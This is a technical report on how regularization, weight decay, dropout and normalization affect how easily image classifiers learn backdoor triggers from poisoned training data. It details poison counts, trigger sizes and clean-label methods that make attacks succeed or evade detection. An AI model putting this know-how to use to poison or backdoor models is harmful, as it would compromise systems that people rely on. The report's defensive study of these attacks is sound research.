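# How training choices affect the learning of backdoor triggers

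## What it means for a model to learn a trigger

A backdoor is a rule that a machine-learning model learns in training without its owner's knowledge. When an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose. On inputs without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not expose the rule. The attacker plants the rule by adding altered examples to the training data, which is called backdoor poisoning. In *BadNets*, an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever the sign carried a particular sticker.

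The number of altered examples an attacker needs depends partly on the trigger and partly on the owner's training choices: how long to train, what learning rate to use, and how to protect against overfitting or leaks of private data. Most trainers make these choices based on accuracy, cost or privacy, without considering backdoors.

### A patch on some photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as bird, frog and truck. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports 93.65% accuracy for a common type of network after normal training on CIFAR-10.

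Suppose an attacker picks 75 training images at random, covers a 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner of each with a black-and-white pattern, and changes all 75 labels to "bird", the target class, even when the image shows a frog or a truck. These 75 images are the poisoned examples. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is their share of the training data, here 0.15%.

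The trainer notices nothing and trains on everything. Two tests then tell the story. The share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly is its *clean accuracy*. For the other test, someone pastes the patch onto the test images and counts how many the model now calls birds. This is the *attack success rate*, which Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write as a conditional probability:

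Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here f is the trained model, T is the operation that adds the trigger, t is the target class and y is the true class of image x. The condition y ≠ t excludes real birds, since classifying a patched bird as a bird is correct.

Tsipras and his co-authors reproduced the patch attack on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 poisoned images were enough for a very high success rate. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned far more images, 10% of the training set, and reached 100%. Their poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 85.43%, against 89.12% for the same network trained on clean data. A trainer without a clean model for comparison could easily attribute the lower accuracy to an unlucky choice of settings.

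The triggered test images are new to the model, so a high success rate means it has learned a general rule about the patch, not merely memorised 75 pictures.

### Who controls what

The attacker in this example changes only the data. The trainer is honest, works on trusted machines and chooses every setting. Gu and colleagues started from a different situation, in which the user outsources all of the training to a firm that is itself the attacker. The firm can add poisoned examples, change the learning rate, or write the network's weights by hand. Training settings can't protect anyone there because the attacker chooses them, so their effect on triggers is a practical question only when someone else chooses them.

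Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about those controls. Tsipras and colleagues assume full knowledge of the architecture and the procedure, reasoning that most projects use the same standard parts. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) assume no such knowledge in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of image triggers. An attack designed with knowledge of the trainer's choices is called an *adaptive attack*, and resistance measured against an attacker without that knowledge may not hold against an adaptive one.

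The amount of poison is a natural measure because adding poison takes effort. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) argue in *Mithridates* that when data is scraped or crowdsourced from many users, this effort grows roughly in proportion to the poison count, because the attacker has to create accounts, maintain them and get past moderation. A set of training choices (a *recipe*) that raises the necessary count from 75 images to 300 makes the attacker do about four times the work, but does not stop the attack.

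### How training turns poison into a rule

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from their labels. *Gradient descent* computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats. The *learning rate* sets how far they move at each step. In practice, each step uses only a small random sample of the data, called a *batch*. One pass through all the data is an *epoch*.

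A network that is flexible enough can keep lowering its training loss by fitting quirks of its training examples, which doesn't help on new inputs and may hurt. This is called *overfitting*, and methods for limiting it are called *regularization*. One common method adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, so the network fits a quirk only if doing so reduces the rest of the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

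Tsipras and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, or 100 epochs, with batches of 50 images. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it tenfold after 40,000 steps and again after 60,000. If 75 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, about 7% of batches contain at least one poisoned image.

A small number of poisoned images can teach a model a trigger partly because their labels are false. Early in training, a patched frog labelled "bird" has a high loss, and the usual loss functions give more weight to examples that the network gets wrong. The frog's shape doesn't predict the false label, since thousands of other frogs are labelled correctly. The patch does predict it and is the same in every poisoned image, so the small corrections add up in the weights that respond to the patch. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, argue that a more complex model gives more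 importance to outlying examples, including poisoned ones. If so, the settings that control overfitting should also affect how readily a model learns a trigger.

### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

Poisoned examples with a false label, like the patched frog, are *dirty-label* poison. Anyone who looks at one can see that the label is wrong, and they are not hard to find. Tsipras and colleagues planted 100 among 50,000 images and ranked all the images by their loss under a small classifier trained on 1,024 clean examples. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned.

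*Clean-label* poison avoids this giveaway because the attacker alters only images from the target class and leaves their labels correct. Simply adding a patch to these images hardly works. When Tsipras and colleagues patched a quarter of the target class, 1,250 images, attack success passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A patched bird labelled "bird" still looks like a bird, so the network can classify it correctly without the patch, and training does little to make it learn the patch. They then distorted each image slightly before adding the patch, using pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier, so that the ordinary features no longer reliably indicated the class. With 75 such images, attack success exceeded 50% for half the classes.

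To check what the network was relying on, they also compared its loss on the distorted images with and without the patch. With the patch, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, but without it the loss stayed high throughout training. The network had learned the trigger and very little about the distorted images themselves.

The distinction between dirty-label and clean-label poisoning still matters. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the labelling strategy as strongly influencing which defences can work, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports systematic differences between dirty-label and clean-label backdoors in language models. A training choice that limits one type of poisoning may have no effect on the other, so a measurement of resistance means little unless the reader knows which type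 the experimenters used.

### Measuring how easily a model acquires a backdoor

Researchers usually fix a poisoning rate and compare attack success. Wu and colleagues do so at five rates from 0.1% to 10%. This takes little compute, but the result depends on the rate. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks were already close to 100% success at a rate of 0.5%, and attack success can't distinguish two recipes that both reach 100%. Researchers also don't agree on a rate, and the earlier papers that Abad and colleagues tabulate use rates from 0.5% to 50%.

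Another measure of how readily a model learns a trigger is the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs for a given success rate. The experimenter trains a model repeatedly with the same recipe, raising the poisoning rate each time, and plots attack success against that rate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the *resistance point* as the inflection of this curve, where a fast rise gives way to a slow one. In practice they use the poisoning rate at which attack success is midway between its lowest and highest values. The resistance point depends on both the recipe and the trigger. For their CIFAR-10 model, it was 0.006%, or three images, with a deliberately easy trigger covering 5% of the input, and about 0.19%, or nearly a hundred images, with a one-pixel trigger. Cinà and colleagues use a related measure, which is how steeply the loss on triggered inputs starts to fall as the poisoned data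 is given more weight in training.

The remaining measure is speed, the number of steps or epochs before the backdoor appears. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. The training loss fell faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones every time, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. (A low loss on poisoned training images is not quite the same thing as success on new images with the trigger, though the two usually go together.)

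These measures need not agree. The figures below are invented, for two recipes trained on the same data with the same trigger.

| Measure | Recipe A | Recipe B | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success at 0.1% poisoning | 30% | 5% | B |
| Attack success at 1% poisoning | 75% | 99% | A |
| Resistance point | 0.4% | 0.2% | A |
| Epochs until attack success passes 50%, at 1% poisoning | 4 | 15 | B |
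| Clean accuracy | 93% | 93% | equal |

A model trained with recipe A starts to learn the trigger from very few poisoned images but needs many more before the backdoor is reliable. With recipe B, the model does not learn the trigger until the number of poisoned images reaches a threshold, and then it learns the trigger almost perfectly. On a training set of 50,000 images, an attacker who can poison 50 would prefer that the trainer use A, while one who can poison 500 would prefer B. Even 500 may be too few if training with B stops after ten epochs. Whether a training choice "helps" can therefore depend on which number of poisoned images and epochs an experimenter reports.

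### Acquisition, retention and removal

All of these measures concern *acquisition*, the initial learning of the backdoor. *Retention* is the backdoor's survival through later training for another purpose. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier for American traffic signs on Swedish ones, without trying to remove the backdoor. The backdoor survived, and the new model did about 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

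*Removal* means deliberately erasing a learned backdoor, and ordinary further training can fail here too. Li and colleagues set aside the fifth of their training data that looked most suspicious and tried several ways of cleaning a model with a 100% attack success rate. After fine-tuning, in which they continued training all the layers of the finished network, the rate was still 99.12%. A new network trained from scratch without the suspicious data had a rate of 11.21%.

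How easily a model learns a backdoor does not predict how hard the backdoor is to remove, so results about removal are weak evidence about learning. Poisoning more of the training data makes a backdoor easier to learn. But when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on a small clean sample, the attack success that remained rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell sharply. They suggest this is because fine-tuning changes the weights less when a model already classifies the clean sample well. At a poisoning rate of 5%, one of their models already classified 99% of the sample correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changed its weights. At 10%, the figure was 92%, and fine-tuning changed the weights enough to remove the backdoor.

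*Incidental resistance* is slower learning of a trigger caused by a choice the trainer made for another reason, such as accuracy or privacy. A *deliberate defence* is a change the trainer makes to training to prevent or remove backdoors. For example, the defence proposed by Li and colleagues picks out the 1% of examples with the lowest loss early in training and later raises their loss, which reduced the patch's attack success to 3.04%.

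### Two traps in reading the results

A training recipe can seem to resist backdoors because the model learns nothing well. A model trained with a learning rate of zero would never learn a trigger, but it wouldn't learn its main task either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that one group of settings raised the resistance point on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 104, while clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 46.9%. Few people would deploy a model that inaccurate, so its resistance is of little use. Reports of attack success or resistance points should therefore include clean accuracy.

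The opposite error is to credit a backdoor with mistakes that the model would have made anyway. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested text classifiers on triggers based on sentence structure or writing style. On a set of film reviews, two models trained only on clean text gave the attacker's label to 25% and 48% of the sentences with the structural trigger. For style triggers such as biblical or poetic English, the rate was 79% to 85% for clean models and 90% to 98% for poisoned ones. Rewriting a sentence can change its meaning or make it so odd that the classifier mislabels it, and the usual formula counts both as successful attacks. When the trigger was a set of fixed inserted words, the clean rate was only 9%.

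Shen and colleagues propose subtracting the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's. A comparison of training choices needs a separate clean model for each recipe, because heavy augmentation or added noise can change how often a network errs on altered inputs even without poisoned data.

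## Regularization strength and the amount of poison a trigger needs

When regularization penalizes large weights, a single number, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty, and a very high λ leaves the model hardly able to learn. For simple models, a short calculation shows how the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on λ.

### The backdoor learning curve

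Cinà and colleagues studied the effect by adding the poison gradually. They multiply the loss on the poisoned examples by a number β and raise β from 0 to 1. For each value of β, they look for the weights w that minimize

L(D, w) + β L(P, w) + λ Ω(w)

Here L(D, w) is the loss on the clean training examples, L(P, w) is the loss on the poisoned ones, and Ω(w) measures the size of the weights, for example as the sum of their squares. The poison has no effect on the model when β = 0, and a poisoned example counts as much as a clean one when β = 1.

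The *backdoor learning curve* plots the loss on triggered test inputs against β. This loss is low when the model gives the attacker's label, so a curve that drops at small values of β means the model is easy to backdoor. In a toy example with points on a plane, Cinà and colleagues compared two penalty strengths. The loss on triggered points was already low at small values of β with λ = 1, but became low only when β reached 1 with λ = 10.

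Raising β has nearly the same effect as adding poisoned examples. Because the losses add up, 100 similar poisoned examples at β = 0.5 affect the model's parameters about as much as 50 at full weight.

### The slope at zero

To compare models with a single number, Cinà and colleagues take the slope of the curve at β = 0. It measures how quickly a clean model starts to learn the backdoor when the first trace of poison enters its training:

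slope = − ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(poison)

Each factor has a plain meaning:

- ∇L(poison) is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training examples, taken at the clean model's weights. It gives the direction and force with which the poison pulls on the weights, and it grows with the number of poisoned examples.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training objective, including the penalty. It describes how steeply the objective rises when the weights leave their best values. Its inverse turns the pull into a movement: the same pull moves the weights a short way where the objective is steep and a long way where it is flat.
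- ∇L(test) is the gradient of the loss on triggered test inputs. It turns the movement of the weights into a change in the loss that the attacker cares about.

The formula follows from the gradient of the objective being zero at the best weights. When β rises slightly, the weights must move to keep the gradient at zero, and solving for that movement gives −H⁻¹ · ∇L(poison). Multiplying this by ∇L(test) gives the slope. The slope equals a sum of influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang used in 2017 to estimate how much a single training example affects a single prediction.

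The penalty enters mainly through H. If Ω is the sum of squared weights, the penalty adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction. This hardly matters for a weight that the clean data already determine firmly. But if a corner of the image is black in every clean example, a trigger placed there relies on weights that the clean data don't constrain. All of the curvature for these weights comes from the penalty, so doubling λ halves their response to the poison.

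The raw slope is negative when the backdoor is being learned, and it can be any size. Cinà and colleagues therefore rescale it:

θ = −(2/π) arctan(slope)

This number lies between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means the poison hardly changes the loss on triggered inputs, and a value near 1 means the loss falls very fast.

### Results on simple classifiers

Cinà and colleagues tested four simple classifiers. Logistic regression, the ridge classifier and the linear support vector machine (SVM) separate two classes with a flat boundary and differ mainly in their loss functions. The fourth was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows a curved boundary. A parameter γ controls how sharply that boundary can bend.

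Each task had two classes, 1,500 training images and 500 test images. The tasks included telling handwritten sevens from ones in MNIST, airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10, and tench (a fish) from trucks in Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. On MNIST the classifiers worked directly on the pixels. For the photographs, they worked on features extracted by a pretrained AlexNet, an older image network.

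The trigger was a random 3-by-3 patch on the digits, an 8-by-8 patch on CIFAR-10 and a pattern spread over the whole image on Imagenette. The poison was dirty-label, meaning each triggered image carried the label of the other class. Each class had its own trigger, because a linear model can't use the same pattern to push images in two opposite directions. The attacker usually poisoned 10% of the training data, which is a high rate. For the linear models, λ took ten values from 0.0001 to 100, with the range starting at 0.00001 for Imagenette.

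A lower λ, more poison, and a larger or more visible trigger each made the learning curves steeper. For the RBF classifier, a smaller γ made the curves flatter, but λ had a larger effect. Among these simple classifiers, a steeper slope at zero was associated with a higher attack success rate.

In a range of settings, clean accuracy also stayed high while the backdoor failed. In an earlier version of the experiments, Cinà and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 10,000 for the linear models, and clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was above 90% at every setting except one, an RBF classifier at 75%. The trainer could therefore choose λ from a wide range and keep clean accuracy high. They recommend regularizing as strongly as possible while keeping accuracy acceptable. When they doubled the width of the patches or made the Imagenette pattern more visible, fewer settings combined high accuracy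 with resistance to the backdoor.

The tasks may have made this range look wider than it usually is. Telling a seven from a one takes few features, and the experimenters chose their three pairs of digits because the models were most accurate on them. A strong penalty does little harm on such easy tasks. They found similar results on harder pairs, such as bird against dog, but still with only two classes at a time.

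The journal article by Cinà and colleagues is also inconsistent about where the range lies. One sentence places it, for linear classifiers, among weakly regularized models, but the learning curves and conclusions point to strongly regularized ones. Notation may explain the conflict, since SVMs usually use C = 1/λ, so a high C means a weak penalty. Only the strong-penalty reading fits the rest of the evidence.

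### Results on neural networks

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two standard image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on all ten Imagenette classes. They treated a larger network or longer training as a sign of a more complex model, and did not vary λ in these experiments.

| Network | Epochs | Attack success at 5% poison | Clean accuracy at 5% | Attack success at 15% poison | Clean accuracy at 15% |
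|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10 | 41.6% | 95.9% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | 50 | 52.6% | 97.4% | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 72.0% | 97.8% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 80.7% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 98.9% |

At 5% poison, the smallest and most briefly trained network had an attack success rate 39 percentage points below that of the largest and longest trained one, and its clean accuracy was about 3 points lower. At 15% poison, its clean accuracy was still about 3 points lower, but its attack success rate was only 7 points lower, so it offered little protection against the heavier attack.

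The slope was much less informative for these networks than for the simple classifiers. Influence functions are unstable in deep networks, so the experimenters estimated the slope by training with a small β and measuring how far the loss fell. With β = 0.01, all eight estimates of θ were between 0.995 and 1. For ResNet18 after ten epochs, θ was 0.9955 at both poisoning rates, although attack success was 41.6% at one and 88.0% at the other. The estimates were so close partly because the arctangent maps all steep slopes to a narrow range just below 1.

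None of these runs shows what a stronger penalty does in a deep network. In deep networks the penalty is usually weight decay, which the next section covers.

### A worked example

The following calculation is this report's own. It uses ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a squared-error loss and a penalty on squared weights, and tracks only the weight v that the model puts on the trigger.

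Suppose a trigger of size τ appears in a fraction p of the training examples. As long as v is zero, the model's output on those examples misses the attacker's label by a gap r. A weight of v closes vτ of the gap. Averaged over all the training examples, the part of the objective that depends on v is

p(r − vτ)² + λv²

The first term is the remaining error on the poisoned examples, and the second is the price of the weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = pτr / (pτ² + λ). The share of the gap that the model closes is therefore

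vτ / r = pτ² / (pτ² + λ)

We can call pτ² the *strength* of the trigger. The model learns almost none of the backdoor when the strength is far below λ, and half of it when the strength equals λ.

A trigger that changes one pixel by one unit has τ = 1. A 3-by-3 patch of such pixels has τ = 3, because τ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table shows the share of the backdoor that the model learns. For comparison, the last column shows the share it learns of a clean feature that has unit variance and is present in every example.

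| Penalty λ | One pixel, p = 0.1% | One pixel, p = 1% | 3-by-3 patch, p = 0.1% | Clean feature in every example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 91% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% | 8% | 91% |

With a regularization penalty of λ = 0.01 and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the model learns only 9% of a one-pixel backdoor, while the clean feature shrinks by only 1%.

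The attack starts to succeed once the model has learned half of the backdoor. Suppose the model outputs −1 for frogs and +1 for birds, and the attacker wants patched frogs to pass for birds. The gap is about 2, so the answer changes from frog to bird when the patch adds more than 1 to the output. Attack success can therefore rise suddenly even though v increases gradually. The rise comes at a poisoning rate of about λ/τ², the model's resistance point. When λ = 0.01, this is 1% for the single pixel and 0.11% for the patch. Doubling λ doubles the amount of poison the attacker needs, and doubling the width of the patch cuts it to a quarter.

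The same ratio appears in the learning curve. If β multiplies the poisoned part of the loss, the slope at β = 0 is −2r²pτ²/λ. The slope is steeper with more poison or a larger trigger and flatter with a stronger penalty, which matches the experiments.

The effect of λ also depends on whether the trainer averages or sums the losses. The calculation above averages them, so λ is weighed against the poisoning rate. Cinà and colleagues sum them, so λ is weighed against the number of poisoned examples. On 1,500 examples, a penalty of 15 in their form equals a penalty of 0.01 in the averaged form. If a trainer keeps the summed form and moves to a larger data set without changing λ, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the data, and the model learns more of the backdoor at the same poisoning rate.

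### Can a penalty block the trigger and spare the task?

The argument for regularization as a protection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To learn the backdoor, the model needs extra weight on the trigger.
2. The penalty on a unit of weight is the same for every feature.
3. Weight on a rare feature reduces the average loss less than weight on a common one, and the trigger is rare.
4. Therefore some value of λ blocks the trigger and spares the task.

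To look for the extra weight, Cinà and colleagues raised β and tracked the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, and how far the vector turned from its clean direction. In the linear models, the weights generally grew as the models learned the backdoor. On MNIST, the poisoned SVM had high weights in the lower right corner of the image, where the trigger was.

One exception was the classifier for fives and twos, whose weights were already large before any poison and did not grow. Another was an RBF classifier with a high γ and a weak penalty, which was flexible enough to learn the trigger without its weights growing much. An attacker might also choose a trigger that resembles features the model already uses, which would require little new weight. Only some models and triggers therefore need extra weight, and the argument is weaker where they don't.

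A trigger's strength also depends on its size, not just its rarity. To add 1 to the output, a trigger with τ = 1 needs a weight of 1, which adds λ to the penalty. A trigger with τ = 3 needs a weight of only 1/3, which adds λ/9. In the table, the patch at a rate of 0.1% does almost as well as the single pixel at 1%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where a one-pixel trigger needed about thirty times as much poison as one covering 5% of the image, or some 51 pixels. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the ridge formula predicts a factor of 51. They trained a deep network, so this is only rough support for the formula.

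A trainer can't always make up for a large trigger by raising λ further. A stronger penalty also shrinks the weights on the clean features, and the trigger then has less to overcome. Suppose that one clean feature of size 1 separates frogs from birds perfectly. For small amounts of poison, the patch turns frogs into birds once p exceeds roughly

λ / ((1 + λ)τ²)

As λ grows, this threshold rises towards a limit of 1/τ². For a 10-by-10 patch of unit pixels, the limit is about 1%, and an attacker who can poison a little more than that succeeds however strong the penalty is. If the clean feature has size u instead of 1, the limit is (u/τ)², so it depends on the size of the trigger relative to the clean feature.

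Another weakness of the conclusion is that clean features can be rare too. A clean feature, such as the shape of an unusual kind of truck, has the same strength as a one-pixel trigger if both have size 1 and appear in 1% of examples. The penalty then affects both equally, and with λ = 0.01 the model learns half of each.

This limits the choice of λ from both sides. To keep the model from learning more than half of the backdoor, λ must be at least pτ². To keep 95% of a clean feature of strength q, λ must be at most q/19. Both are possible only if the trigger is less than a nineteenth as strong as the weakest clean feature that the trainer wants to keep. Suppose the attacker uses the 3-by-3 patch on 50,000 images. If every useful feature appears in every image, a suitable λ exists for up to about 290 poisoned images. If the trainer also needs a feature that appears in 1% of images, the number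 falls to about three. (How much accuracy real models lose on rare examples is the subject of a later section.)

In practice the trainer knows neither p nor τ, and can't measure attack success without knowing the trigger. Clean accuracy is the only side of the trade-off the trainer can measure, which is why the advice is to regularize as strongly as accuracy allows. But a drop in accuracy on rare examples may barely change overall accuracy.

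### A theory without a penalty

The ridge example and the learning curve both describe a model at the minimum of its objective. A network trained for a limited time may never reach that minimum, and the order in which it learns things then matters. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies this order in a small network trained without any penalty. Earlier theory had mostly considered what a class of models can represent. For example, Manoj and Blum (2021) showed that a successful attack exists whenever the class has a nonzero "memorization capacity".

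In Li and Liu's model, every image is made of patches, each of which is a list of numbers. One patch contains a useful feature u, drawn at random from K equally common ones, and the sign of u gives the class. Another patch contains strong random noise, and the rest contain weak noise. The attacker takes some images from the non-target class, replaces one weak-noise patch in each with a trigger v, and relabels them as the target class. The network compares every patch with a set of adjustable filters and adds up the responses.

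At the start, the filters are random and match every pattern only slightly. The response function is nearly flat for weak matches, so a filter learns a pattern faster the better it already matches it. The match with the trigger grows at a rate proportional to p‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the trigger's size, or norm. The match with a given clean feature grows at a rate proportional to ‖u‖²/K, because each feature appears in only one image out of K. The times the network needs to learn them are roughly

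trigger: 1 / (p‖v‖³)  clean feature: K / ‖u‖³

both multiplied by the same constant. The power is three because a larger pattern also starts with a better match to the random filters.

Li and Liu set the size of the clean features to 1 and prove that the network learns the trigger first and the clean features later if p‖v‖² is much greater than 1/K, where p is the poisoning rate, ‖v‖ is the size of the trigger and K is the number of clean features. With high probability, the trained network has both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. The same network trained on clean data does not respond to the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger must be much larger than about 3.2 to meet the condition with ten clean features, and much larger than 1 with a hundred. A task with more clean features is easier to attack because each feature appears less often.

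p‖v‖² is the same as the trigger's strength pτ² in the ridge example. That strength had to exceed λ there, and here it has to exceed 1/K, the strength of a single clean feature. Together, the two results suggest a limit on regularization. A penalty that blocks the trigger and keeps the clean features has to be above pτ² and below 1/K. No such penalty exists when pτ² is greater than 1/K, and these are the conditions under which Li and Liu prove that the attack works. This is an inference from two simple models, since Li and Liu do not analyse a penalty.

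Their proof needs strong assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the network has two layers, of which only the first one learns.
- The trigger is at right angles to every clean feature, so that learning one does not directly help or hinder learning the other.
- The clean features are all equally large and equally common. This leaves out tasks that mix common and rare features, where a penalty does the most uneven damage.
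- The trigger is at least about as large as a clean feature, but no larger than the order of the strong noise.
- The poisoned examples are a vanishing share of the data, and the network has far more adjustable weights than there are training examples.

The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition for an attack to succeed, so it does not prove that a smaller or rarer trigger would fail.

Li and Liu tested how the amount of poison affects attack success on MNIST, using a patch trigger and training sets of different sizes. Clean accuracy was above 99% in every run. The table shows some of their attack success rates.

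| Training images | 1% poison | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 69.0% |
| 4,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 85.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 6,000 | 0.3% | 84.3% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| 8,000 | 7.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 79.2% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Attack success rises steeply with the poison rate, as the ridge example would suggest. With 4,000 training images, raising the rate from 2% to 3% increased attack success from 1% to 86%. In larger training sets the jump came at a lower poison rate, but the number of poisoned images needed varied much less. Attack success was around 80% with 120 poisoned images out of 4,000, 120 out of 6,000, and 100 out of 10,000. Only the smallest set needed clearly more, about 200.

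This pattern looks like what a fixed penalty on a summed loss would produce, where the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their rate. A simpler explanation is that the network may have had more time to learn the trigger, since Li and Liu kept their other settings unchanged and a larger training set probably also meant more weight updates.

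## Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing in deep networks

In the ridge example, a penalty on large weights held back the trigger because the trigger was rare and needed weight of its own. Some evidence suggests that deep networks behave similarly. Abad and colleagues found that image networks with more weights were more vulnerable to backdoors, and they point out that large networks can learn a complex pattern from a handful of examples. But having fewer weights is different from penalizing large ones. To limit overfitting, trainers of deep networks more often use weight decay, dropout or label smoothing, none of which works quite like the ridge penalty.

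### Weight decay and normalization layers

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each training step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as a penalty on squared weights.

Many deep networks also contain normalization layers, which change the effect of weight decay. Batch normalization takes a unit's output, subtracts its average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If all the weights feeding the unit double, its output and standard deviation double too, so the normalized output stays the same. Such weights are *scale-invariant*, meaning that only their direction affects the normalized output. Weight decay can therefore halve them without weakening the network's response to a trigger or to anything else.

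The decay still affects training, because the length of the weights determines how far each step turns them. If the weights are halved, the network computes the same function but the gradient doubles, so each step is four times as large relative to the weights. The literature reviewed in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) often writes this *effective learning rate* as η/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weights.

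*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that without weight decay, the weights grew and the effective learning rate fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 epochs. With weight decay, the rate stayed roughly constant within each stage of training. This difference accounted for nearly all of weight decay's improvement on new data.

When a network uses both normalization and weight decay, the growth and shrinkage of its weights can balance. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) gives the effective learning rate at that balance as √(2ηλ). For a learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01, so each step moves the weights by about 1% of their length. Quadrupling either η or λ doubles this figure. However, the balance may not be stable. In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin (2026) solved a small normalized regression model exactly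 and found that the balance point is unstable when the learning rate is constant.

Raising λ in such a network therefore mostly raises the effective learning rate. A later section on learning rates covers whether this helps or hinders the learning of a trigger.

Some layers are not scale-invariant. *FixNorm* (2021) gives the example of a classifier's final layer, which turns features into a score for each class and usually has no normalization after it. Applying weight decay to this layer clearly changes the results, so the effective learning rate can't fully explain weight decay's effect. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank the weights of the two scale-invariant layers much more than those of the final layer, in tests at a learning rate of 0.03 and four decay strengths from 0.01 to 0.1.

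### Normalization can cancel the penalty on rarity

The final layer is where weight decay most resembles the ridge penalty, but even there it may not single out the trigger. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose a hidden unit outputs a when the trigger is present and zero otherwise, and the trigger appears in a fraction p of the examples. The unit's average output is pa, and its standard deviation is a√(p(1 − p)). After normalization, its output on a triggered image is

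√((1 − p) / p)

At a poisoning rate of 0.15%, this is about 26. The final layer needs only a small weight on the unit to change the predicted class.

In the ridge example, the strength of a trigger was pτ², where τ was its size. Here the normalized output replaces τ, so the strength is p × (1 − p)/p = 1 − p, which is almost 1 for any rare trigger. A feature of unit variance that appears in every image also has a strength of 1. The decay in the final layer would then shrink the weights on both by about the same proportion, and the trigger's rarity would no longer increase the shrinkage.

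This is an extreme case. Hidden units usually respond to several patterns at once, so normalization amplifies the trigger less. Networks also compute the averages batch by batch during training, so in a batch of 50 with one poisoned image, the normalized output is 7 instead of 26.

Few studies have directly tested weight decay against backdoors. Lachnit and Karame (2025) varied it in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, but in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. Attackers completely control some participants, including their training settings, while the honest participants choose their own settings.

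Weight decay had only a minor effect on the backdoor while the attackers were active, but it substantially affected how long the backdoor lasted after they left. To limit attacks, Lachnit and Karame emphasize the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs each participant trains between updates.

### Dropout does not penalize rarity

*Dropout* sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero at each training step. At a dropout rate of δ, each value becomes zero with probability δ, and the network divides the remaining values by 1 − δ to keep the average unchanged. After training, the network uses all the values.

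It may seem that dropout should weaken a backdoor, since the network can't count on seeing the whole trigger. In a linear model it does, but it weakens everything else by the same proportion. The ridge example makes this easy to check, in another calculation of this report's own. As before, v is the weight on the trigger, τ its size, p the poisoning rate and r the gap to close. Dropout on the inputs replaces the penalty λv² with the variance that it adds to the output:

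p [ (r − vτ)² + (δ / (1 − δ)) v²τ² ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives the share of the gap that the model closes:

vτ / r = 1 − δ

The poisoning rate p cancels because dropout can remove the trigger only from examples that contain it, so a rare trigger has both a small benefit to the average loss and a small penalty. The trigger size τ also cancels because a larger trigger adds proportionally more noise.

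The table compares the shares that the model learns under each method, for a trigger or feature of size 1.

| Method | In 0.1% of examples | In 1% of examples | In every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty, λ = 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| Input dropout, δ = 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Input dropout, δ = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

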